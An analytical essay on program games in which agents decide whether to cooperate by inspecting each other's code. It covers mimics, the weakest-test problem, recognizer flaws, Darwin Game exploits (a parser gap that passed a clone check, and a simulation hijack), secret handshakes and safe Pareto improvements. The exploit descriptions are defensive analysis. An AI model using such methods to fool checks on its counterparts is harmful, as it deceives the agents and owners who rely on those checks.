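As Critch pointed out, a stray comment is enough to break exact matching, so developers have a reason to ignore part of the source code. Developers who want to cooperate while keeping some code of their own can exempt that code from the comparison, but a mimic can then hide its defection in the exempt code.

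An agent that simulates its counterpart does worse against one that decides whether to cooperate by tossing a coin each time it runs than against an unconditional defector. If ε is small, the coin-tosser cooperates in the simulation and then defects in the real encounter about a quarter of the time. But it would earn more by always cooperating, so an attacker has no reason to use this strategy unless it wants to hurt the agent. The larger risk is that simulating an attacker means running code the attacker wrote.

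### Attackers choose the weakest test

Suppose an agent has three tests that wrongly accept 1%, 2% and 20% of the hostile programs aimed at them (invented figures). An attacker who picks a test at random succeeds (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.20)/3 = 7.7% of the time. An attacker who has read the agent's code aims at the third test and succeeds 20% of the time. A single program that could attempt all three tests would pass at least one 22% of the time if its chances on each were independent.

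Adding a test can lower the average error rate without making the agent safer. A fourth test with a 1% error rate would bring the average down to 6%, but an informed attacker would target the weakest test and still succeed 20% of the time. Eliminating errors from the two strict tests wouldn't change this, but halving the weakest test's error rate would halve the attacker's success rate.

Averages can also lead a developer to add a scheme that loses more than it gains. Suppose 30% of encounters are with attackers and the agent has only the two strict tests. Adding the third test raises an informed attacker's success from 2% to 20%, so m is 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.054. A developer using averages would see a rise from 1.5% to 7.7% and put m at about 0.019. If the third test has a marginal coverage of 2%, it gains 0.04 per encounter, which is more than 0.019 but less than 0.054, so the developer would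 add it at a net loss.

The agent could make its weak test harder to exploit by drawing one test at random in each encounter. This would reduce false acceptances but turn away most genuine partners. If each scheme covers a different 20% of counterparts, accepting anyone who passes any test is worth 1.2 − 0.06 = 1.14 before other losses. With a random draw, an attacker who targets the weak test succeeds about 7% of the time, but the agent recognizes only a third of its genuine partners and the total falls to 0.38.

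A low error rate gives little protection against an attacker who can practise. If a test is deterministic, each program either always passes or always fails, and a 1% error rate means only that 1% of some sample of hostile programs passed. An attacker with a copy of the recognizer can generate programs privately and submit the first one that passes. Finding one takes about 100 tries on average at 1% and five at 20%, and that program then passes every time until the developer changes the test. Practice doesn't help if a theorem proves that m is zero, because no hostile program can pass.

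Language models make this kind of search easier. *Import AI 440* (Clark, 2026) describes work by the company Sakana on Core War, a 1980s game in which programs fight each other. Models wrote programs that kept adapting to beat a growing list of past opponents. A recognizer's developer should expect attackers to use models the same way once the recognizer is public.

Published accuracy figures for language models as judges don't measure how well they judge programs written to fool them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, people wrote the test programs to play well, not to deceive a reader. The models were also significantly less accurate on programs that made random choices, so an attacker would submit one of those. Agents instructed to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents in the same experiments, which is somewhat reassuring, but a determined attacker would have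 many more attempts than they had.

### Flaws in the recognizer's code

Suppose each scheme has its own module and each module has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw. If flaws occur independently, the probability that at least one of five modules has one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. An attacker still has to find the flaw, but can choose which module to attack. Running the modules' tests in a fixed order doesn't protect the later ones, because a hostile program can fail the earlier tests on purpose to reach a later one.

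Modules that share code don't have independent chances of a flaw. If all the risk lies in a component that all five use, such as the parser that reads the counterpart's program, the chance of at least one flaw is 2%. If the risk is split equally between the shared component and each module's own code, the chance is 5.9%. The expected number of vulnerable modules is 0.1 whether the risk is independent, split or fully shared, but a flaw in the shared component affects all five modules, while independent flaws usually affect only one.

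Sharing code between schemes is therefore safer for an agent that any single flaw would ruin. If each flaw disables only the schemes it affects, sharing doesn't change the expected loss, but the losses come all at once. When developers share a library, a flaw in it exposes every agent that uses it, so attackers have more reason to look for one. However, more people may also be checking the library, and one repair fixes every agent that installs it.

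The developer calculates a flaw's contribution to a in the marginal rule by multiplying the flaw's probability by the loss it would cause, then dividing by the number of encounters. For example, a serious flaw that would lose an agent 500,000 points over 100,000 encounters amounts to a loss of 5 points per encounter. If each module independently has a 2% chance of such a flaw, adding a fifth module raises the chance of at least one flaw by 0.98⁴ × 0.02, or about 1.8 percentage points. If an attacker is certain to find any flaw, a is about 0.09, and the new scheme needs a marginal coverage of 4.6% to offset it. A scheme that relies entirely on code the agent already contains adds nothing to a.

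### The Southampton team

A team from the University of Southampton showed how much a group of programs can gain by recognizing each other. The team won an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament held at a 2004 evolutionary computing conference to mark the twentieth anniversary of political scientist Robert Axelrod's two tournaments. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every program played every other, noise occasionally changed a program's move, and researchers could enter more than one program. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the winning entry.

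The programs couldn't read each other's code, so each Southampton program opened with a fixed sequence of moves that identified it to its teammates. Ordinary members cooperated with each other and defected against strangers. They also always cooperated with their team's leader, a program that always defected against them and earned 5 points a round by doing so. The leader played tit-for-tat against everyone else.

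The Southampton researchers entered four teams of 28 programs, and one leader won with 13% more points than the best program from outside the team. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, a press report, says that only 60 of the 223 entries were Southampton's. By either count, Southampton supplied at least a quarter of the field. Much smaller teams often won in the researchers' own simulations. Against 18 other programs, with one move in ten going wrong, a team of two won 48% of tournaments and a team of five won 96%.

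Rogers and colleagues also had to deal with false acceptances. A stranger might open with the code word by accident. A longer code word made this less likely but delayed cooperation. Members also kept watching any program they had accepted as a member, and switched to defection if it defected more than noise would explain. They couldn't catch an impostor posing as the leader this way, because they expected the leader to defect. The leader therefore had its own code word, and since any two programs met only once, a rival had almost no chance to learn it.

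These defences would not work in a one-shot program game. The code word would be in the published source, where anyone could copy it, and an agent can't watch for a second defection if there is only one move. The leader's advantage also came from the rules of the contest. A leader and a member together earned 5 points a round, while two cooperating programs earn 6, so an owner who keeps the earnings of all its agents would do better with ordinary cooperation. The result shows that a private signal can support cooperation when rivals have no chance to learn it.

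### A coalition of clones and its imitator

In a later contest on LessWrong, programs could read each other's source code. The organizer, lsusr, gives the rules in *The Darwin Game* (2020). Each pair of programs played at least 100 turns, and on each turn both programs named a whole number from 0 to 5. If the two numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored the number it had named. Otherwise, neither scored. Each program started with 100 copies, and its share of all the points in a round became its share of the copies in the next.

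An entrant called Vanilla_cabs proposed a coalition around a common program, CloneBot, which would check that its opponent had the same code. Two clones would take turns playing 2 and 3, so they always shared the full 5 points. The check ignored one part of the program, the payload, which would take over in round 90 so that members could compete with each other after the clones had eliminated everyone else. Vanilla_cabs wrote that there was "no way to cheat" the check, but another entrant, Measure, warned that someone might get past it and that one bug in the common code could disqualify every clone at once.

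Multicore joined the coalition to betray it and spent more than eight hours looking for a gap in its check. The check read program files slightly differently from Python, the language that ran them. Multicore used the difference to write a program that passed as a clone but ran its own instructions from the start. At least two other members had looked for a way around the check without finding this one. Vanilla_cabs had also deliberately left a weakness in an early version to see who would report it. About three people saw that version, and one reported the weakness.

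According to the concluding post of *The Darwin Game*, Multicore's program took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 and eventually replaced everyone else. The clones died out before round 90, so their payloads never ran. Bugs in the game engine had spoiled two earlier runs, and the coalition won one of them. The official run is a single result, and the imitator might have lost against different opponents.

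The imitator won by sharing points with the clones as a real clone would have, while continuing to cooperate with outsiders as the clones became more aggressive towards them. A clone that met the imitator scored as much as it would have against another clone, and lost only in the competition for shares of the population. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma where owners care about their own payoffs, such a program would be an acceptable partner. But Multicore could have used the same gap in the clones' check to defect, and the clones could not have detected this beforehand. In program games too, a check can fail even when the people who wrote it have the counterpart's complete source code.

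The tournament also included a more serious code flaw. AbstractSpyTreeBot chose its moves by running the opponent's code, and its author had published it a week before entries closed. *The Darwin Game* describes how Measure wrote a program that used this simulation to replace AbstractSpyTreeBot's decision function with one that always played 0. Measure's program could then play 5 every turn and take all 500 points. Measure estimated that AbstractSpyTreeBot would face this program in only about 4% of its matches and expected it to go on doing fairly well. The organizer also used a fresh copy of each program for every match, so the damage ended with the match. An agent that keeps running after an attack and has access to its owner's money could lose much more.

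Fear of such attacks limited which opponents were simulated. The organizer warned that a program that got stuck while simulating an opponent might be disqualified, along with all its copies. Multicore's program therefore simulated only opponents whose code was too simple to hide an attack. The only ones it ended up simulating were helper programs that two other people had entered on Multicore's behalf.

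A developer can reduce the damage by running each test in an isolated process that can only return yes or no. An attacker who takes over the test can then cause a false acceptance but can't access the rest of the agent. In the earlier example, a flaw lost the agent 5 points per encounter. With isolation, if attackers make up 30% of encounters and all of them are falsely accepted, the loss is 0.3 points per encounter, and the fifth module's contribution to a falls from 0.09 to below 0.006. But isolation takes time. One entrant in the Darwin Game considered running opponents in a separate process to keep them from detecting the simulation, but found the organizer's time limit too short.

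### The secret handshake

Evolutionary game theorists have long studied coalitions like the clones' and the imitators that exploit them. In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson introduced the argument now called the *secret handshake* in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*. A population is at an *evolutionarily stable strategy* if no small group of mutants using another strategy can spread. Robson considered games with several such strategies, some better for everyone than others, and added mutants that can send a signal without reducing their payoff and see whether an opponent sends it too. The mutants play the better strategy with each other and the old one against opponents that don't signal, so they lose nothing against those opponents. They spread, and the population permanently leaves the worse strategy.

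Cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is not an evolutionarily stable strategy, and there the gain doesn't last. Let a share x of the population be handshakers, who send the signal and cooperate only with others who send it. Let a share y be mimics, who send the signal and always defect. The rest defect without signalling. With the payoffs used so far, the average earnings are:

| Type | Formula | x = 0.1, y = 0 | x = 0.9, y = 0.05 | x = 0.2, y = 0.7 |
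|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain defector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Handshaker | 1 + 2x − y | 1.2 | 2.75 | 0.7 |
| Mimic | 1 + 4x | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Without mimics, handshakers earn more than defectors, however few handshakers there are. But a mimic always earns more than a handshaker, so mimics spread once one appears. When mimics outnumber handshakers by more than two to one, handshakers earn less than plain defectors. Under the marginal rule, a free test stops being worth having at the same ratio.

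A new handshake can then restart the process. *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) studies these cycles with a signal that lowers the sender's payoff. As mutations become very rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average. The abstract of the version published in 2001 makes the weaker claim that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods. There was generally more cooperation when mutual cooperation gave a much higher payoff than mutual defection and when the gain from defecting against a cooperator was small, although a larger gain sometimes led to more cooperation.

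A scheme based on a copyable signal, such as a code word or a distinctive comment, has a limited useful life. Its false acceptance rate may be close to zero at first, but a low rate makes the scheme popular, which gives people a reason to write mimics. An estimate of m from the first months would then be too low for later years.

### Is code harder to fake than a signal?

A program can send a signal and still defect, because the signal is separate from the action. But the code that chooses a mimic's action must contain instructions to defect, and a test that examines those instructions correctly will find them. FairBot, full exact matching and, as Barasz and colleagues prove, PrudentBot are safe from mimics for this reason.

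Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010) show more generally in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* that if players can observe each other's strategies with certainty, any feasible outcome of a one-shot game can be reached in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies.

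This reply to the secret handshake argument works only if the counterpart runs the code it showed. If nothing guarantees this, an attacker can publish an honest program and run a different one. The published program is then only a signal, and mimics can spread as before, no matter how rigorous the test is. In a tournament, the organizer provides the guarantee by running the submitted files. Agents that meet on the internet need a substitute, such as a third party that runs both programs, or hardware that certifies which program it has loaded. The agent then has to trust that substitute too, and an attacker who can defeat it gets past every scheme that relies on it.

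The organizer ran Multicore's imitator from exactly the file that the clones had checked, but the check had interpreted the code incorrectly. A test must therefore interpret code the same way as the machine that runs it. For a proof-based recognizer, this includes the step that translates the counterpart's program into a logical statement. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof may describe a program other than the one that runs.

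The inspected code must also determine the counterpart's action. A program that gets its action from a remote server can defect on the server's instruction even if its disclosed code is accurate. The same is true of a program that calls a language model, if the model's owner can change the model after the inspection. In these cases the agent has to inspect the server or the model as well, or treat the counterpart as one it can't verify.

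The agent must test what the counterpart will do to it in this encounter, not how the counterpart treats sample opponents. Even simulating the counterpart against this agent can mislead if the counterpart can tell it is being simulated. Several entrants in the Darwin Game considered ways to detect simulation.

Finally, the test's own code has to be correct. The theorem that FairBot never cooperates with a defector applies to its design, but a faulty implementation could still accept an invalid proof. The developer can reduce this risk by using separate programs to search for proofs and check them. A mistake in the search program can then waste time or miss a proof, but it can't cause a false acceptance if the checker is sound. Duclaux and colleagues did this with the proof assistant Lean, whose small central program, the kernel, checked each of their results. An agent built this way needs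 to trust only the checker and the translation, provided it keeps the search program isolated from the rest of its code.

The conditions are easiest to meet for short programs that an organizer runs. Duclaux and colleagues consider full transparency a strong assumption. A company may let others query its model without showing them the weights, or agents may know only that they come from the same model family. An agent that can't fully inspect its counterpart has to act on a belief about it, and mimics have an incentive to look like cooperators.

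## When does a narrow recognizer beat a broad one?

A narrow recognizer accepts few schemes or designs, and a broad one accepts many. An agent using the marginal rule decides on one scheme at a time, but some conditions shift all of these decisions in the same direction. Schemes may also divide the gains from cooperation differently, which gives an agent a reason to refuse even honest partners.

### Conditions that favour each

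A narrow recognizer does better when nearly all cooperative counterparts use the same scheme. Suppose one scheme covers 60% of encounters, ten others cover 0.5% each, cooperation raises the agent's payoff by 2, and each supported scheme lowers its payoff by 0.02 per encounter (invented figures). Supporting the main scheme adds an average of 0.60 × 2 − 0.02 = 1.18 per encounter. Each of the others gains 0.01 and loses 0.02, so an agent that supports all eleven averages 0.10 less per encounter than one that supports only the main scheme.

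Hostile counterparts strengthen the case for a narrow recognizer, because an attacker can aim at the weakest of the agent's tests. Larger possible losses do too, since an agent that can sign away its owner's savings needs stricter tests than one that trades favours worth a few cents. A narrow recognizer's shorter code also makes it easier to prove how the agent will behave. Going from two tests to ten increases the number of pairs the developer must check for interference from one to 45.

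A broad recognizer does better when the population is divided among many schemes. If thirteen schemes cover 5% of encounters each, the total is again 65%, but an agent gains only 0.08 per encounter by supporting one of them and 1.04 by supporting all thirteen. Too narrow a recognizer therefore loses 0.96 per encounter, compared with the 0.10 lost by too broad a recognizer in the other population. With these numbers, a developer who can't tell which population the agent will face should lean towards breadth, which is also the minimax-regret choice.

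| Condition | Favours a narrow recognizer | Favours a broad recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over designs | Most cooperative counterparts use one scheme | They use many different schemes |
| Hostile counterparts | Many, and they can read the agent's code | Few, or a theorem rules out mimics |
| False acceptance | Loses a lot, perhaps permanently | Loses little, or the agent can cap the loss |
| False rejection | Loses little, because other partners are easy to find | Loses a lot, because partners are rare or valuable |
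| Tests | Slow, or in need of much new code | Quick, or built from code the agent already has |
| Verification | Someone must prove how the agent behaves | Trials are enough |
| Terms | Schemes divide the gains differently | All schemes give the agent the same share |

Changing two conditions together can reverse which recognizer is better. For example, a scheme that admits cooperators in 10% of encounters and mimics in 5%, with an overhead of 0.05, is worth 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.10, so the broader recognizer is better. The table shows how that value changes.

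| First change | Second change | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimics rise to 12% | Each mimic takes 2 from the agent instead of 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Mimics rise to 30% | Each cooperator adds 4 instead of 2 | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Mimics rise to 25% | All payoffs are ten times as large | −0.10 | 1.45 | −0.55 |

In the first row, the scheme is still worth recognizing after either change alone but not after both, because the total loss is the number of mimics times the loss from each. In the second row, more valuable partners offset a sixfold increase in mimics. In the last row, the loss from mimics exceeds the gain from cooperators, so higher stakes increase the net loss.

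A dispersed population can also favour the narrowest possible recognizer. If the overhead per scheme is 0.12 instead of 0.02, it exceeds the benefit of each of the thirteen 5% schemes, so the agent should support none of them. The 60% scheme in the concentrated population would still have a net value of 1.08.

### Acceptance thresholds in animals

Biologists have a theory of how strict such tests should be. An animal often has to decide whether another is a nestmate or an intruder, or whether an egg is its own. *The action component of recognition systems* (Liebert and Starks, 2004) describes how the animal compares the cues it perceives with a template and responds according to how much they differ. Because the cues of welcome and unwelcome individuals overlap, a stricter threshold keeps out more unwelcome individuals but also rejects more welcome ones. In 1989 H. Kern Reeve worked out where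 the threshold should lie, given how often the animal meets each kind of individual and how much harm each kind of error does.

The logic carries over to a recognizer that gives each counterpart a suspicion score and accepts scores up to a threshold t. Let q be the share of cooperators, G the gain from accepting one and L the loss from accepting a defector. Let f(t) and g(t) be how common a score of t is among cooperators and among defectors. The best threshold satisfies

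q × G × f(t) = (1 − q) × L × g(t)

because loosening the threshold slightly then gains as much from extra cooperators as it loses to extra defectors. For illustration, suppose cooperators' scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and defectors' scores one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The loss L is 1.

| Share of cooperators | Gain from accepting one | Best threshold | Cooperators rejected | Defectors accepted |
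|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.35 | 9% | 26% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.25 | 40% | 4% |
| 10% | 18 | 1.35 | 9% | 26% |

When cooperators become rarer, the agent should reject 40% of them to keep defectors out. If each cooperator is also worth nine times as much, the best threshold returns to exactly its original value.

*The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) summarizes an experiment by Downs and colleagues, who found that honeybees accepted both nestmates and strangers more often when nectar conditions improved. Bees from other colonies rob honey, and robbery does less harm when nectar is plentiful, so the model predicts a looser threshold. The increase in both kinds of acceptance fits this prediction. If the bees had instead become better at telling the two apart, they would have accepted more nestmates and fewer strangers.

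Scharf and colleagues found 361 papers that cited Reeve's work, of which 45 derived a hypothesis from it. The results agreed with the prediction in about 80% of those 45 papers, partly agreed in 11% and disagreed in 9%. Reeve co-wrote the review. More than three-quarters of the 45 papers concerned the same one of Reeve's six models, so the support covers many species but only a narrow range of situations.

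In that model, the agent has to judge whichever counterpart arrives. In other models, it can reject one candidate and look for another, and this difference alone can reverse which recognizer is better. Suppose a narrow recognizer accepts 30% of counterparts, all cooperators, and a broad one accepts 60%, of whom one in six defects. An agent that meets one counterpart and can't look for another earns 1.6 on average with the narrow recognizer and 1.9 with the broad one. Now suppose the agent needs only one partner and can keep looking, but loses 0.1 from its payoff for each counterpart it meets. The narrow recognizer then earns 3 − 0.1/0.3 = 2.67 on average, and the broad one 2.5 − 0.1/0.6 = 2.33. The narrow recognizer earns more as long as each meeting reduces the payoff by less than 0.3.

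The analogy with programs fails in three places. First, moving a threshold can only trade false acceptances for false rejections, or the reverse, but a better test of source code can reduce both, and a sound proof search accepts no defectors. Animals can sometimes reduce both errors too. *Postural analysis reveals persistent changes in paper wasp foundress behavioral state* cites a study in which carpenter ants became more accurate at both accepting nestmates and rejecting strangers after exposure to an alarm pheromone.

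Second, the calculation takes the defectors' scores as given, but an attacker who has read the recognizer can write a program that scores just inside the threshold. In the first row of the table, using the recognizer yields 0.78 more per encounter than refusing everyone. If every defector can choose its score, that advantage falls to 0.41. In the second row it falls from 0.08 to −0.78, and no threshold that admits any cooperators does better than refusing everyone. Biologists have encountered a milder form of this problem. Scharf and colleagues describe paper wasps that made more errors of both kinds when their nests contained a parasitic species, possibly because the parasites manipulated them. They call for models that include manipulation.

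Third, a bee at the entrance only admits or refuses arrivals, whereas an agent that accepts a counterpart may also be accepting a particular division of the gains.

### Schemes with unequal terms

Every scheme so far has given each side 3. Suppose instead that scheme X gives the agent 3 and its counterpart 1, scheme Y gives the agent 1 and its counterpart 3, and both sides get 0 if they share no scheme. A fraction y of counterparts support only Y, and the rest support both schemes.

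If the agent recognizes only X, it earns 3 from every flexible counterpart and nothing from the others, or 3(1 − y) on average. If it recognizes both schemes and flexible counterparts choose the one they prefer, everyone uses Y and the agent earns 1. The narrow recognizer does better when 3(1 − y) exceeds 1, that is, when y is below two-thirds. At y = 0.5, it earns 1.5 on average, even though half of its encounters fail.

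The two-thirds figure depends on who chooses the scheme and how bad failure is. If two flexible agents toss a coin between X and Y, recognizing both earns 2 − y, and a narrow recognizer does better only when y is below one-half. If failure yields d instead of 0 and flexible counterparts again choose Y, the threshold is 2/(3 − d). If failure yields −3 for each side, as in a lawsuit, the threshold falls to one-third.

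Since the agent can read its counterpart's code, it could insist on X with flexible counterparts and accept Y only from those that support nothing else. This policy earns 3 − 2y, which beats both simpler policies for any y strictly between 0 and 1. But it rewards counterparts for refusing X. A developer whose flexible agent earns 1 against this policy could earn 3 by removing its support for X, and y would rise.

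### When both sides hold out

The two-thirds calculation also applies to the counterpart's developer. If that developer expects mostly flexible agents, they will support only Y for the same reason that the first developer supports only X. The two agents then share no scheme and earn 0.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé describe two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and disagreement is worth nothing. One possible program demands its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that always demands the other slot. A principal who expects to face it should submit a program that always demands their own favourite. Holding out is worth 3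 if the other program gives way and nothing otherwise, while conceding is worth 1, so holding out is better if the chance of meeting the yielding program is above one-third. If both principals think the chance is that high, both hold out and the meeting never takes place. Reading each other's code doesn't help, because neither program has an instruction to respond to what it reads.

How often this happens depends on what developers believe, but there is a natural balance point. Let h be the share of agents on each side that hold out, and suppose that two flexible agents toss a coin. Holding out earns 3(1 − h) on average and flexibility earns 2 − h, so the two payoffs are equal when h is one-half. A quarter of encounters then fail because both agents hold out, and the average payoff is 1.5, compared with 2 if all agents were flexible.

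A third scheme that always tosses a shared coin between X and Y would be an obvious compromise. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, point out that every impartial standard of fairness recommends a fair coin when the game is symmetric, as this one is. They are more worried about asymmetric games. In one of their examples, the first outcome pays 4 and 1, the second pays 2 and 2, and failure pays 0:

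- The first outcome has the highest total, 5 against 4.
- The second is best for whoever gets less, 2 against 1.
- A coin toss gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product of 4.5 is the highest available. Maximizing this product is the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems.

Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for cases where developers separately train agents on incompatible standards of this kind. The agents can fail to agree even if every developer is reasonable.

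In one set of experiments, agents were trained independently and then paired. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, where only one outcome counts as cooperation, the pairs usually cooperated. In two asymmetric games, pairs trained on the same standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs trained on different standards did much worse. In one of these games, agents classified some of a counterpart's attempts at a fairer division as defection and punished them. A recognizer that knows only one scheme can make the same mistake.

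The researchers also gave agents a list of acceptable standards instead of a single one. When an agent detected its counterpart following a different standard, it drew a new one from its list, and it punished only real defection. In the simpler asymmetric game, coordination failed only when the two lists had nothing in common. But an agent that accepted both maximizing the total payoff and reducing inequality ended up reducing inequality whenever its counterpart accepted nothing else. Stastny and colleagues conclude that flexibility prevents breakdowns but also exposes agents to exploitation, and that no choice of list removes this trade-off.

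These experiments support recognizing more schemes when counterparts are stubborn, but they don't overturn the two-thirds calculation, because they show what happens for given lists and the calculation depends on how common each list is. The agents also played repeated games, in which a failed first round loses little. An agent with only one round has to find the shared scheme by reading code, and it can't try again if it holds out and is wrong.

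### Safe Pareto improvements

If hold-outs are hard to prevent, agents can try to make them less harmful. A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one party better off and none worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that are certain to be Pareto improvements, or at least to make nobody worse off, however the parties would otherwise have bargained. The parties then don't have to agree on what is fair, or even predict who would have won.

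Their example is a desert between two countries, each of which lets a trusted negotiator decide what to do. If both send armies to claim the desert, they fight and get −3 each. If one claims it and the other only defends its border, the claimant gets 2 and the defender gets 0. If both only defend, they get 1 each. The countries could also stay unarmed and send only a leader to claim the desert, but an armed country would invade an unarmed one, so the negotiators never choose to disarm.

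Suppose both countries instruct their negotiators to consider only the unarmed options, and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were worth −3. The negotiators now face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. But a clash now means two leaders arguing in a desert instead of a war, and this is really worth 1 to each country. If each negotiator makes a claim a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Neither country can do worse than before, however often the negotiators make claims.

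The argument makes three demands on the situation:

- Negotiators must never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and taking such options away must not affect their play.
- They must play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this precisely: some matching of outcomes that preserves the structure must also match what the players do in the two games.
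- The instructions must be public, binding and conditional on each other. A country that disarmed alone would get −5.

Programs that read each other's code can meet the last condition fairly easily. The second condition is harder to guarantee, because a negotiator who knows the −3 is fictitious might behave more boldly.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé apply the idea to players who do have beliefs about each other's programs. Their renegotiation programs need both sides to select the same improvement, which seems to bring back the original problem, since each side may propose a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé reduce it by letting each program name a whole set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program:

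1. The programs work out what their default rules would do. In the meeting example, both hold out and get 0.
2. The first program accepts any outcome that pays it up to 3 and its counterpart up to 1. The second accepts the reverse.
3. The two sets overlap where neither side gets more than 1, and a fixed rule picks the best point in the overlap, which is slot 3.

Each side gets 1, the same as if it had conceded completely. In general, players provably do at least as well, by their own beliefs, with a program that guarantees them the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that allows no further Pareto improvement. The fallback is safe to offer because it never gives a stubborn counterpart more than a concession would have. Nothing above this floor is guaranteed. A coin toss would pay each side 2, but either may prefer to insist on something better for itself.

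The theorem requires each player to be certain that counterparts won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate, and that adding the fallback to its set won't make a counterpart withdraw other offers. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026), DiGiovanni reports a flaw in the original paper's program, which offers the fallback to any counterpart that uses the same kind of program, even one that has become more aggressive because of the offer. Offering it only to counterparts whose demands haven't changed would probably fix this, but nobody has yet confirmed that the proof would still work.

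The flaw matters for the choice of recognizer because a fallback can encourage developers to hold out. With a fallback of 1, holding out in the example earns 3 − 2h and flexibility still earns 2 − h, so holding out is now better unless everyone does it. If developers act on this, they all hold out, and the average payoff drops from 1.5 to 1.

| Arrangement | Agents that hold out | Average payoff |
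|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 50% | 1.50 |
| Fallback of 1 each, same recognizers as before | 50% | 1.75 |
| Fallback of 1 each, developers adjust to it | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sale of the surplus to an outsider | 50% | 2.00 |

The agenda distinguishes two conditions for ruling this out. The weaker condition requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement. The stronger condition requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not take part. Developers who all hold out because they expect a fallback can satisfy the weaker condition and violate the stronger one. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have not settled which is necessary. In the example, the result is either a gain of 0.25 or a loss of 0.50, depending on which condition applies.

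The last row of the table uses an idea from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026). The agents first play for symbolic results, and commit to carrying out X or Y even if the symbolic result is failure. In that case, they give the whole gain of 4 to an outsider who bought the right to it beforehand. If failure has a probability of one-quarter, that right is worth 1, so each agent receives 0.5 in advance. Every outcome improves by the same amount, and holding out becomes no more attractive. The scheme needs payments that both sides value equally, a buyer who can't influence the result, and a sale price that stays hidden until the agents have played.

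Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested how often safe improvements exist in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments between the players made improvements larger and much more common. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, because each player can use payments to propose an improvement that favours itself.

Each of these methods works only with counterparts that also support it. A renegotiation program checks whether the other program has the right form, so the fallback is one more scheme to recognize, with its own coverage and overhead. Agreeing on its format is easier than choosing between X and Y, since neither side gains from a different format. If a share r of the counterparts that support only Y also support a fallback worth 1, an agent that recognizes X and the fallback earns 3(1 − y) + ry before overhead. This is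 more than an agent that recognizes both X and Y earns when y is below 2/(3 − r). That threshold is two-thirds if none of those counterparts support the fallback and 80% if half do.

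## How does the choice affect which designs other developers adopt?

The marginal rule treats the population of designs as fixed, but every developer who follows it changes that population. When an agent starts recognizing a scheme, the agents that already use the scheme gain a partner. This makes the scheme more useful, so more developers build it in. Everyone then assigns it a higher prior probability, including the developers whose earlier prior justified recognizing it.

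A prior can therefore be self-fulfilling. The scheme in the earlier example lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 per encounter, adds 2 when the counterpart also supports it, and breaks even when 5% of agents support it. At present 4% do, and developers who estimate this correctly leave the scheme out. Existing supporters gain an average of only 0.08 per encounter, less than the 0.1 they lose, so they drop it too and the share falls to zero. If all developers had expected a share of 10%, they would all have added the scheme and the true share would have been 100%.

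### Network effects

Economists call this a *network effect*, which means that a product is worth more to each user when more people use it. Telephones are the obvious example. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) also gives the examples of computers, whose owners get more software when more people own the same kind, and cars, which are easier to get repaired if the brand is common.

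In their model, a buyer values a product at r + v(y), where r is the buyer's own taste and y is the number of users the buyer expects in the product's network. Firms take these expectations as given when they decide how much to sell, and an outcome counts only if the expectations come true. If the products work together, buyers count every firm's customers in y and there is exactly one such outcome, but there can be several if they don't.

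The table shows the results for two firms with no production costs, tastes spread evenly below a maximum of 1, and v(y) = 4(1 − 2⁻ʸ). These numbers are illustrative.

| Products | What buyers expect | Sales | Profits | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible | Firm 1 will dominate | 2 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Incompatible | An even split | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 4 |
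| Compatible | An even split | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.25 and 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |

The firms in the first row are identical, and firm 1 dominates only because buyers expect it to. Firm 2 would dominate if buyers expected that instead. Compatibility would raise the total gain from 6 to 9, but firm 1's profit would drop from 4 to 2.25, so firm 1 will resist it. Katz and Shapiro find more generally that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would raise welfare, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would reduce welfare.

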